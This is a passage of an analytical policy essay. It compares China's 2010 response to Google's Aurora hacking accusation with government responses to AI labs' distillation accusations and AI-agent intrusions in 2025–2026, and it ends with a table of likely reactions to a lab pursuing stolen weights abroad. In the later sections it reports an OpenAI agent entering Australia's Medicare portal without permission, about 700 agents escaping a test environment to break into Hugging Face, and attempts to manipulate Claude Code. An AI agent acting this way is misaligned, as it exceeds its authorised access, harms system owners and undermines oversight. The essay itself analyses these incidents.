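Beijing's first known contact with Google after the announcement was about search filters. On 13 January the State Council Information Office, a censorship body, asked Google's staff in Beijing why the filters on google.cn had stopped working for several hours. Google blamed a technical fault, and the office accepted this, according to *Google Day 2* (2010), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Beijing that WikiLeaks later released. A day later, the government had still not raised the announcement with Google.

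In public, officials avoided the accusation. At the Foreign Ministry's briefing on 14 January, reporters asked the spokeswoman, Jiang Yu, how China would investigate the attacks, and she referred them to the "relevant authorities". When a journalist said that nobody could identify these authorities, she suggested faxing the questions to the ministry, according to the U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *January 14 MFA Press Briefing* (2010). She also said that Chinese law prohibited hacking, but avoided a question about whether the law applied to the government's own hackers.

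Jiang preferred to talk about openness, stressing that "China's internet is open" and welcoming foreign internet companies that operated "in accordance with law" (transcript in China Digital Space's *China's Internet is open*). Xinhua, the state news agency, headlined its report of these remarks *China says its Web open, welcomes Int'l companies* (2010).

*Google Day 2* describes Jiang and other officials as "rejecting allegations of Chinese responsibility", which overstates what they said. In the embassy's fuller record of the briefing, Jiang neither accepted nor denied the charge. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology declined to comment because it did not have enough information.

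Officials seem to have tried to keep the dispute small. Google had caught them off guard, and they did not want the dispute to become a referendum on censorship, according to a New York Times article excerpted by China Digital Times, a website that follows Chinese media. In the first week, no senior official publicly attacked Google, and People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran no formal editorial against it. Su Hao, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, told the Times that the government wanted to handle the issue "on a commercial level".

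Some newspapers were already treating the dispute as political. On 14 January the 21st Century Business Herald quoted a scholar at Tsinghua University who thought Google might be the third American weapon against China that year, after the trade war and arms sales to Taiwan. The article was translated in *Media Reaction* (2010), the daily press summary of the U.S. Embassy in Beijing.

The next day, Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by People's Daily, said Google had surprised China by moving so quickly from complaining about an attack to demanding that China end its censorship. The newspaper objected mainly to the censorship demand. It said Google was welcome to stay if it got used to Chinese law, according to the U.S. Embassy in Beijing.

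### From deflection to denial

On 19 January another Foreign Ministry spokesman, Ma Zhaoxu, said that foreign companies had to follow Chinese law and that "Google is no exception", according to the CECC's *Chinese Official Calls Chinese Internet "Open" in Response to Google Issue* (2010). He also called China the "biggest victim" of hacking and gave a recent attack on Baidu as an example, according to the U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *January 19, 2010 MFA Press Briefing* (2010).

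By 20 January, Global Times had published an editorial headlined "The world does not welcome the White House's Google". The newspaper argued that Google could easily become a tool for spreading American values abroad. Government officials repeated the accusation that day, according to a Financial Times report excerpted by China Digital Times.

On 21 January, Vice Foreign Minister He Yafei urged the United States not to "over-interpret" the Google case or let it affect relations. Clinton gave her speech on internet freedom later that day. The next morning, an official on the Foreign Ministry's US desk told an American diplomat that he was "very happy" the speech had not mentioned specific Chinese cases or individuals. He presumably meant dissidents, since Clinton had discussed Google. A few hours later the ministry published a much harsher statement. American diplomats inferred that the order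 to publish it had come from higher up, according to the U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *Secretary's Internet Freedom Speech* (2010).

The harsher statement, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Ma Zhaoxu's Remarks on China-related Speech* (2010), accused the United States of using internet freedom as an excuse to attack China. It did not mention Google. It repeated that hacking was illegal in China but still did not deny that the government was involved.

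The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the first explicit denial when a spokesman told Xinhua that the accusation of government involvement was "groundless and aims to denigrate China". Global Issues' *US-CHINA: Spat Escalates Over Internet Freedom* (2010) dates the interview to Sunday 24 January, while AFP's *Google row caps rapid souring in Sino-US ties* (2010) dates it to Monday 25 January. The ministry had said eleven or twelve days earlier that it knew too little to comment, and the spokesman does not explain in the published quotations what it had learned since.

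Analysts told AFP that Clinton's speech had caused the change of tone. Beijing-based Russell Leigh Moses said that the closer she got to Google, the more the affair looked like a conspiracy to many Chinese officials. The order of events mostly supports him, although the editorial about the "White House's Google" appeared before she spoke. Clinton had announced the speech on 12 January, so the newspaper may have been responding in advance.

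After Clinton's speech, People's Daily alleged that American officials and companies were colluding, citing how close together the speech and Google's announcement had come, according to the U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *Google Update* (2010). The Mail & Guardian's *Chinese media scorn US for ‘politicising’ Google affair* (2010) reported that a leading newspaper claimed China could live without Google.

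One of the embassy's contacts told diplomats that many Chinese citizens believed in such a plan. He cited Google's donations to Obama's campaign and Clinton's dinner with technology executives on 7 January as confirmation. The dinner is poor evidence of a plot, since one of Clinton's staff had suggested in an e-mail that she use it to ask Google for money for a pavilion in Shanghai. But Beijing could not read that e-mail in 2010, and the timing would have looked suspicious to anyone already worried about American intentions.

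### The Hong Kong redirect and the licence

Google kept filtering google.cn for more than two months while it tried to negotiate. *Google negotiating ways to keep presence in China* (McDonald and Liedtke, 2010) reported that the company wanted to keep its Beijing research centre, its advertising sales staff and a new mobile phone business. Google would not say how many people it employed in China, but analysts estimated about 700. It had already postponed the launch of its latest phones there because of the dispute.

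On 22 March Google began redirecting google.cn visitors to its Hong Kong site, where it offered uncensored results in the simplified Chinese characters that mainland readers use. Hong Kong had its own legal system, and the mainland's censorship rules did not apply there. Google called the arrangement "entirely legal". It also said the Chinese government had been "crystal clear" in their discussions that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement.

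After the redirect, Google no longer removed results itself, but mainland users' searches now crossed the border, where China's filters began blocking some results almost immediately. Xinhua quoted a State Council Information Office official as saying that Google had broken a written promise to filter its results and was wrong to blame China for the hacking.

On 30 March, searches on every Google site failed in mainland China for about a day. Early reports suggested that the block was accidental. Google's search addresses had started to include the letters "rfa", which may have triggered filters meant to block Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster. Journalists who covered China disagreed about whether the authorities had blocked Google on purpose.

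Google's Internet Content Provider licence, which a commercial website in China needs, gave Beijing a clearer way to pressure the company. The licence was due to expire at the end of June. Officials threatened to revoke it over the redirect, according to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010). Drummond said that without the licence Google would "go dark in China".

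Google gave up the automatic redirect but little else. Visitors to google.cn now had to click once on a landing page to reach the Hong Kong site. On 9 July Google said that China had renewed the licence.

This was a mild outcome for a company that had publicly defied the censors and accused hackers in China of stealing from it. Beijing could have closed google.cn and perhaps the sales offices. It may have wanted to keep Google's engineers and advertising business in the country, or it may have decided that its internet filters at the border made a harsher penalty unnecessary.

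### Google's losses in China

The usual figures for Google's share of the Chinese search market are 36.2 per cent in August 2009 and 1.7 per cent in November 2013. Both appear to come from a 2013 NBC News report, and they are less precise than they look. Other estimates for 2009 and early 2010 are lower, and research firms measure share differently, some by advertising revenue and others by use. If the two figures come from different firms or methods, subtracting one from the other gives a falsely precise measure of the decline. But a fall from around a third of the market to a few per cent is too large for differences in measurement to explain.

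The government's near-total block on Google's services began on 27 May 2014, after Google's share had already collapsed, so it cannot explain the fall. According to *Google Day 2*, an unnamed industry contact told the embassy in January 2010 that Gmail would suffer sporadic interruptions and that a complete block on google.com was possible. He was roughly right, though the near-total block came four years later.

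The move to Hong Kong is the most likely cause. Google warned that the service might be slower for users, and a search that triggered China's filters could fail altogether. Baidu ran inside China and was fast and reliable. Advertisers had reason to follow the users, and analysts cited by McDonald and Liedtke had expected more advertisers to leave if Google also closed its sales offices.

Google might have lost ground anyway. Baidu was already well ahead, Kai-Fu Lee had left as head of Google's Chinese business before the announcement, and Google also faced smaller rivals such as Sogou. The number of internet users in China grew from 384 million at the end of 2009 to 772 million by 2018. Many of the new users first went online when Google was awkward to use, so its share could fall even if its existing users stayed. These factors would not normally cut a strong second-place company's share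 to below 2 per cent in four years, but they probably made the fall steeper.

Google lost less money at first than the market share suggests. The U.S. Embassy in Beijing cited a Beijing Youth Daily report that put Google's 2009 income in China at 2.27 billion yuan, about $330 million at the time. McDonald and Liedtke reported that most of Google's Chinese revenue came from advertisements on google.com, the American site, rather than google.cn. Missing the chance to grow with the market hurt Google more than the initial loss of revenue.

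Google later tried to return to the Chinese search market. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a prototype search engine for China that would have removed banned results and reportedly linked searches to users' phone numbers. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness about the project. In December The Intercept reported that Google had effectively shut it down after a clash with its privacy team, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated it.

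Days after the project became public, People's Daily published and soon deleted a column saying that China might welcome Google back if the company followed the rules on content. The deletion makes it hard to treat the column as policy, but the column suggests that at least some people in the party's press did not see the 2010 accusation as a reason to keep Google out permanently.

### Whether anyone objected to the entry

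No Chinese official or state newspaper is known to have complained that Google entered a server in Taiwan, though the story was easy to find. The New York Times opened its 14 January article with it, and Gizmodo put it in a headline.

The Foreign Ministry's briefing on 19 January is a better test of whether Beijing complained about the server than its briefing on 14 January, which took place before the Times article appeared. The embassy's record of the later briefing covers Google, Baidu and hacking but contains no such complaint. The record is only a summary, but American diplomats would have had good reason to note a charge that an American company had hacked a computer.

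The apparent silence of Global Times about a break-in by Google is more telling. On 25 January the newspaper was looking for examples of American hypocrisy about hacking. AFP reported that it called the United States the first country to launch cyber warfare and recommended the golden rule. Hacking by Google would have been an ideal example, but the passages AFP quoted do not mention it.

The editors may not have known about the report that Google gained access to a computer in Taiwan. A blogger copied a Chinese summary of the New York Times article below the original on 15 January. The summary says that the engineers traced the attack to the computer, and it mentions a counterintelligence operation through the server. It leaves out the statement that Google gained access to the machine, so anyone who relied on the summary could have missed this.

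Editors and officials who did know that Google had entered the computer in Taiwan had a reason to keep quiet, because complaining would have invited questions about what Google found there. According to the Times, the evidence pointed to the mainland. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, so it could have accused Google of hacking a computer on Chinese territory, but it apparently never did.

Taiwan's government also seems to have said nothing about the entry. The only known official comment came from Lee Hsiang-chen, who ran the national police's internet crime unit. *Google attacks used addresses based in Taiwan* (Chao, 2010), published in the Taipei Times, reported him as saying that his department had not yet received information about the Taiwanese addresses used in the attack. He also said that Chinese hackers often went through Taiwan because it had fast connections, poorly secured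 servers and a common language. Chao drew on the New York Times article for other details but did not mention Google's access to the server, so he may not have asked Lee about it.

Chao's report is also relevant to whether the owner gave Google permission. Citing the Wall Street Journal, he wrote that five of the six internet addresses used in the attacks belonged to Era Digital Media, an online entertainment company, and the sixth to Syspower, a financial software maker. The New York Times later counted seven servers in Taiwan, according to China Digital Times. Era's representatives told Chao on 15 January that they were unaware of the matter.

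If Google entered one of Era's machines, the answer from Era's representatives is slight evidence that Google had not asked the company first. But no account identifies the machine Google entered. Era might have rented the address to a customer, and its representatives might not have known what its technicians had agreed to. Lee's remark is also only slight evidence that Taiwanese police did not copy the server for Google, since another unit could have done so without telling his.

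If Taipei had formally protested to Washington, the protest might appear in the American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks obtained. About 4,000 of them came from the unofficial US mission in Taiwan, according to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation. No such protest has become widely known. Taiwan was waiting for American weapons that month and had little reason to start a quarrel over an entry that Google had not officially confirmed. But a complaint made in a local newspaper or in private could easily be missing from English-language accounts, so the lack of a known protest does not show that Taiwan approved.

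### What Beijing was angry about

Google announced its refusal to censor and made its accusation in the same blog post, and American support followed within hours. The dates of Beijing's complaints help show which of these it was objecting to.

| Possible grievance | First known complaint from officials or the Chinese press |
|---|---|
| Google's refusal to censor | 14 January: the Foreign Ministry says that internet companies must operate "in accordance with law" |
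| Apparent US backing | 14 January: a scholar in the 21st Century Business Herald; officials repeat the theme by 20 January |
| The accusation of hacking | 24 or 25 January: the industry ministry calls it groundless |
| The entry into the Taiwan server | None known |

Beijing probably objected most to Google's challenge to censorship. One of the embassy's contacts said Google had created a dilemma for the government "not because of the cyber-security aspect" but because it had challenged the legal limits on content. He thought officials would try to rally nationalists by accusing Google and Washington of imposing Western values, but that a demand for uncensored search was hard to present as an attack on China. He added that the episode had made Google attractive to Chinese users, "like the forbidden fruit", while Baidu now looked like a boring state company.

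This is the most direct evidence about the causes, but it comes from one unnamed contact in *Google Update*, a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Beijing. The cable also contains the claim that the Politburo directed the hacking, and the apparent source of that claim later disowned it. The public record does support the contact's account of the causes, since officials answered questions about hacking with statements about internet law.

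The accusation may have angered Beijing even though the denial came late. If the government had ordered the attack, it would have wanted to avoid the subject, and if it had not, it might have needed time to find out who did. Later events suggest that an accusation alone could provoke Beijing. In 2011 Google said that attempts to steal Gmail passwords appeared to have come from China. By then it had already stopped censoring, and it made no new demand alongside the charge. Xinhua called the claim "evil-intentioned" that same week and quoted a researcher who complained that Google had published no evidence, according to Scientific American's *Cyber War-of-Words Escalation*. The comparison is imperfect because Beijing had more reason to see Google as hostile by 2011.

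American backing made the reaction worse. The harshest statements came after Clinton's speech, and the Foreign Ministry directed its statement of 22 January at the United States. Another contact told the U.S. Embassy in Beijing that the Politburo Standing Committee had discussed internet freedom several times since Google's announcement. He said its members agreed that the issue had replaced traditional human rights as the "battleground" with Washington. But the embassy also reported that President Hu Jintao had advised against letting it seriously disrupt relations.

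Relations were already getting worse for other reasons. Obama and Hu had promised to work together when Obama visited China in November 2009, but the Copenhagen climate conference in December ended in recriminations. In an article translated by the U.S. Embassy in Beijing, the Chinese analyst Yuan Peng called Copenhagen the turning point. According to the embassy, China Youth Daily said that Obama was attacking China to prepare for the midterm elections and had no interest in saving Google.

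Beijing reacted more strongly to the arms sale to Taiwan, which Washington announced at the end of January, than it had to Google. Ma Zhaoxu said the sale would severely damage China's "core interests" and inevitably harm cooperation on international issues, and he urged the American companies involved to withdraw. He had made no such threat about Google. According to the U.S. Embassy in Beijing, Global Times led its front page on 3 February with Obama's possible meeting with the Dalai Lama. Its article about Google, on page 14, complained about American pressure for "information freedom" and offered a mock apology for not exempting Google from Chinese law.

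## How governments have received AI labs' accusations and intrusions since 2025

The US government has backed AI labs' recent accusations against Chinese companies more openly than it backed Google's in 2010, and in September 2026 three of its agencies made the accusation themselves. But the labs have mostly complained about distillation (training one model on another's outputs). No confirmed case of a foreign actor stealing a leading AI model's weights is publicly known, so it is unclear how the US government would respond to one.

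An incident in June 2026 is more direct evidence of how a government reacts when an American lab's software enters its computers. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, got into an Australian government website without permission. Australian leaders were angry and promised new laws, but there is no sign that OpenAI had faced any penalty by December. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen to break in, so the case only partly shows how a government would treat a deliberate intrusion.

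### The labs' accusations

The accusation most like Google's came in November 2025 from the American AI company Anthropic. It reported that hackers had used its AI model, Claude, in attacks on about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic said with high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, whereas Google had said only that the attack on it originated in China. Anthropic published little technical evidence, so outsiders could not check this judgement. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify.

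Because the hackers were using Claude, Anthropic could see what they had asked it to do without entering anyone else's computer, an advantage that Google lacked.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic noticed the campaigns because the volume and focus of the prompts did not look like ordinary use. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces good training material for another model. Anthropic said it had used data about the requests to trace these accounts to specific researchers.

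If that is right, Anthropic identified its culprits more precisely than Google did, using only its own records. But it described those records without publishing them, so outsiders again had to take the company's word for it.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party the same month. In the letter, dated 12 February, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work and said Chinese companies were getting round its controls through networks of unauthorised resellers. Google reported the same day that somebody had sent its Gemini model over 100,000 prompts to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google called such copying "effectively" a form of intellectual property theft, but Computer Weekly does not report that Google named a culprit. Anthropic later made a further accusation, against operators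 linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models.

The labs are in an awkward position to make this complaint, because authors, musicians and publishers accuse them of much the same thing. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books, and OpenAI was facing a dozen copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own use of other people's work differed from DeepSeek's, and none of them replied before publication. The accusations against the labs gave Beijing an easy answer, though they have no bearing on whether the Chinese companies used fake accounts.

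### Washington takes up the complaint

President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, endorsed the labs' complaint in an April 2026 memo. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, he wrote that foreign actors were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which hide the real user, to extract the abilities of American models. He accepted that distillation has legitimate uses and did not name specific Chinese models. The administration planned to share intelligence with the labs, work with them on countermeasures and explore action against those responsible.

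Three federal agencies went further on 8 September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused six companies by name: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps to protect American networks.) The agencies said the companies had made millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies had allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get round the American labs' regional restrictions.

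Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, to train its Kimi K3. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government, writing that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not necessarily mean that the government ordered or helped with what they did. The agencies claimed less about the state than Anthropic had in November 2025, but they were more direct about the companies than American officials had been about anyone in January 2010.

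The agencies' evidence is hard to judge. In the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, they list the models and skills that the companies copied but do not explain how they know. The DeepSeek entry also contains a mistake. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. They also say that DeepSeek used this material to train R1, which it released in January 2025, before most of the American models on the list existed. DeepSeek updated R1 later that year, which could explain some of the list but not Sonnet 4.5.

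A smaller problem is that the Moonshot entry includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had already published, so Moonshot would not have needed a fake account to copy from it. These errors do not disprove the main charge, which several labs had made separately, but they suggest that the agencies did not check the details very carefully.

U.S. officials probably found it easier to make this accusation than to accuse anyone over Aurora. They would have had to draw on secret intelligence in 2010, whereas much of the evidence in 2026 was in American companies' own customer records, and the companies had already described it in public. The administration also had its own reason to speak, since the agencies wrote that the copying threatened American technological leadership.

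The agencies recommended that the labs immediately start watching for suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers they give to suspected copiers, and sharing what they learn with each other. A lab can do all of this on its own systems, without entering anyone else's computers in China or elsewhere.

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened penalties for covert distillation, writing that when it amounted to intellectual property theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The Entity List is a US government list of foreign organisations to which companies may not export certain goods without a licence. Bessent did not specify in the statement what evidence would be enough to impose these penalties.

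### Beijing's reply

Beijing responded to the US agencies' claims about distillation within a day, whereas in 2010 it took almost two weeks to deny explicitly that the government had attacked Google. On 9 September 2026 the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and said China's progress in AI came from its own efforts.

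The Commerce Ministry also defended distillation, calling it "a common practice" among AI companies worldwide, including American ones. Beijing could not have answered Google this way, because hacking is a crime in China too. The defence has some merit, since Anthropic, Kratsios and the three agencies all accept that distillation has legitimate uses. But the Americans were complaining about fake accounts, hidden identities and broken terms of use, which the ministry does not address in the published quotations.

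The accused companies said less than their government. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment from the Associated Press, according to an AP report that Broadband Breakfast carried.

The two governments kept talking despite the dispute. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, were already due to discuss AI later that month. On 25 September, after they had met, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The meeting's success suggests that a public accusation against Chinese AI companies need not damage relations for long, even when the US government makes it. But both sides wanted the meeting, so its success does not show that Beijing took the accusation lightly.

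### Distillation and the theft of weights

A company that distils Claude gets a different model that gives similar answers, but never gets Claude's weights. That model may be good at the tasks the company asked Claude about and much worse at others, and the company still has to pay to train it. Someone who stole the weights would have Claude itself, and Anthropic could not cut off their access by closing an account.

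The difference also affects what a lab could find by pursuing the culprits. A distiller has to use the lab's own service, so the lab already has a record of every question and answer, even if a reseller hides who was asking. If someone copied the weights, the lab's logs might show only a large file leaving for an address abroad, which would put the lab much closer to Google's position in December 2009.

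No AI lab or government is publicly known to have confirmed a foreign theft of a frontier model's weights. The February complaints and the main charges in the September advisory concern copied answers, though headlines about "theft" can suggest otherwise. Google's threat intelligence team warned in September that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies and listed model weights among the "high-value targets", WHDH reported. The warning did not say that hackers had stolen any weights.

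The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Most of the companies that Aurora hit kept quiet about it, and a lab that lost its weights would have at least as much reason to do so, or might not know about the theft. But without a confirmed case, we can only infer from the friendly reception in Washington how officials would treat a lab that reported stolen weights. They would presumably take it at least as seriously, since the loss would be greater.

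### The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing got into an Australian government computer. OpenAI had asked the model to research public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then turned to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and gained access to non-public files.

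The harm seems to have been small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and the website did not hold individual patients' records. OpenAI said that the agent had deleted nothing but had created a small test file on the server, so its access was not quite read-only.

Most of the dates come from e-mails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out these messages in order.

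| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion during a review of past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the e-mail |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency |
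| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the intrusion |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's disclosure becomes public |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a review |

Some reports give 18 June for the intrusion and 11 August for its discovery, probably because they use American time. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, 84 days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's e-mail. For most of that time OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. After finding out, it waited about a month, saying it needed to validate and investigate the facts.

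OpenAI also chose a poor way to tell the government. It e-mailed an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security flaws, and the agency did not see the message for almost 36 hours. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the e-mail. The government apparently learned nothing about the intrusion from that meeting, though Altman may not have known about it.

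The Australian government was slow as well. Its systems had not detected the intrusion in June, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI's e-mail. Some officials worried that OpenAI would disclose the intrusion before they were ready to.

### Australia's response

Albanese called the intrusion "obviously unacceptable" and told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He seemed at least as angry that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government and had used a public mailbox to do it. His complaint about the delay was only partly fair, since OpenAI could not have reported in June an intrusion it discovered in August, but the month it took after that is harder to excuse.

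At first, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI would "face legal consequences" (Combs, *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says*, 24 September 2026). Marles said the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the government set up a task force to consider whether a crime had occurred.

Within a week of the disclosure, OpenAI had apologised and promised its own task force in Australia to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government meanwhile ordered its departments to review their outdated computer systems, as CNA reported in *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

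By November the talk of punishment had faded. Albanese now called the direct effects "minor", though he still thought the incident serious. When a reporter asked him whether OpenAI had escaped criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution.

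Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* said that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. Nobody seems to have tested the claim that no law was broken. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. The government ran the website and could presumably have made that report itself, so it seems to have decided not to push for a prosecution.

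It probably had several reasons. The intrusion had done little damage, and a trial would have drawn attention to the government's failure to notice it. Australia also wants to work with the leading AI companies. Marles said the country could not run away from the technology and had to engage with those companies to shape it. People in the industry have also suggested Australia as a place to train new models.

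Intent may have mattered most. Hacking laws generally punish people who mean to enter a computer, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have meant the agent to enter this one. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies should not be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The review suggested a new offence for a company whose AI model does something harmful after the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm.

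This is the main reason the Medicare case is an uncertain guide to a deliberate pursuit. Engineers who broke into a foreign server to look for stolen weights could not rely on the lack of intent that may have helped OpenAI. But they would have a more sympathetic motive, since OpenAI's agent was collecting statistics for a test and nobody had stolen anything from OpenAI.

The server owner's position is more similar, because Services Australia had done nothing to OpenAI and the owner of a relay server is often just as innocent. Albanese's reaction shows that an innocent owner can be very angry even when the intruder comes from a friendly country and takes almost nothing of value. But this owner was a national government. A small business with a hijacked server would have much less power to act on its anger, and it might welcome a warning about the thieves.

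Australia was also already at odds with American technology companies over its ban on social media for children under 16 and its refusal to exempt AI companies from copyright law. Another ally might have handled the matter more quietly, so Albanese's response may not be typical.

The lasting result was a set of plans for new rules. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) had started a broad review on 24 September. Under its *Terms of Reference*, PM&C was to consider whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. In November the government announced that it would require AI companies to report both cyber incidents and misbehaviour by their models. A new regulator could test models independently and fine or otherwise penalise companies that broke the rules. Companies that reported promptly would probably get some protection from penalties.

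The government planned to introduce the legislation in 2027, so it did not apply to OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. They acknowledged that they could still choose whether to tell a victim. Until such a law took effect, a lab that entered a foreign computer on purpose would have the same choice, unless another law required it to report.

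### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI had disclosed another intrusion before the Medicare one. In July 2026 its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

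OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face much faster than for the Medicare intrusion in Australia. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had something specific to look for in its records. No victim had complained about the Medicare intrusion, and OpenAI found it only in August, when it searched a huge number of past tests for misbehaviour. Given the order of events, the attack on Hugging Face may have prompted this search.

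METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI paused part of its training of new models for two weeks. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). No criminal charge or fine over the attack is publicly known.

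This was a more serious intrusion than the one in Australia, and American politicians were willing to investigate a leading American lab over it. But OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the attack caused no dispute between governments. Hugging Face also had its own security staff and could talk to OpenAI directly. The owner of a hijacked server abroad might have neither advantage, and might never learn that a lab had accessed it.

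## How an AI lab that pursued weight thieves abroad would probably be received

An American AI lab that entered a foreign server to look for its stolen weights would probably avoid prosecution at home, and the state it accused of the theft would probably not complain. It is harder to predict how the country hosting the server would react. Deleting the weights would make all of these reactions worse and would rarely eliminate every copy. The lab could often learn as much by asking the company that owns the server.

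These are inferences, because few if any authors seem to have discussed Aurora or hack-backs in connection with stolen weights. The closest work, by Raghavan and colleagues, discusses AI agents that follow an attacker onto other people's computers, but not model theft. An essay on Just Security, a law and policy site, covers how the US government should respond to distillation.

### The hypothetical theft

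Suppose a lab finds that somebody has copied the weights of one of its models to a rented server in a third country. The lab suspects hackers in China. Like Google, it knows the server's address from its own traffic logs, but it doesn't know who rented the server or where the weights went next.

At two bytes per parameter, the file is about 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second can send it in just under four and a half hours. A thief who first compressed each parameter to half a byte, losing some quality, could send it in little more than an hour.

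The lab would probably need longer than that just to notice the theft. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover that its agent had entered the Medicare website. Google was much faster, but if it took three weeks to get into the Taiwan server, a thief with this line could have sent the file more than 100 times in that time. So before the lab starts looking, it should assume that other copies exist.

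A lab also cannot control a stolen copy of its model. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo explains that a lab's monitoring no longer matters once a thief can run the model independently. The thief can also remove the safeguards the lab trained into it.

### Likely reactions to five responses

The table gives the probable reactions to five things the lab could do. A prediction is strong if more than one episode supports it and moderate if one close episode does. It is weak if it depends on someone's silence or on a case that differs in an important way.

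| Response | US government | Accused state | Transit state | Customers and other labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the hosting company | No objection (moderate) | Probably unaware (weak) | No objection (weak) | Little interest (weak) |
| Going through the police | Supportive (strong) | Denies involvement (moderate) | Cooperative but slow (weak) | Little interest (weak) |
| Looking inside without permission | Tolerant, though less than in 2010 (moderate) | Silent about the entry (weak) | Quiet or angry, depending on the owner (weak) | Divided (weak) |
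| Deleting the file | Less tolerant (weak) | More likely to complain (weak) | Angrier (weak) | Uneasy (weak) |
| Accusing a state in public | Supportive (strong) | Denies it and criticises Washington (strong) | Says little (moderate) | Other labs sympathetic (moderate), customers worried (weak) |

### Asking the hosting company

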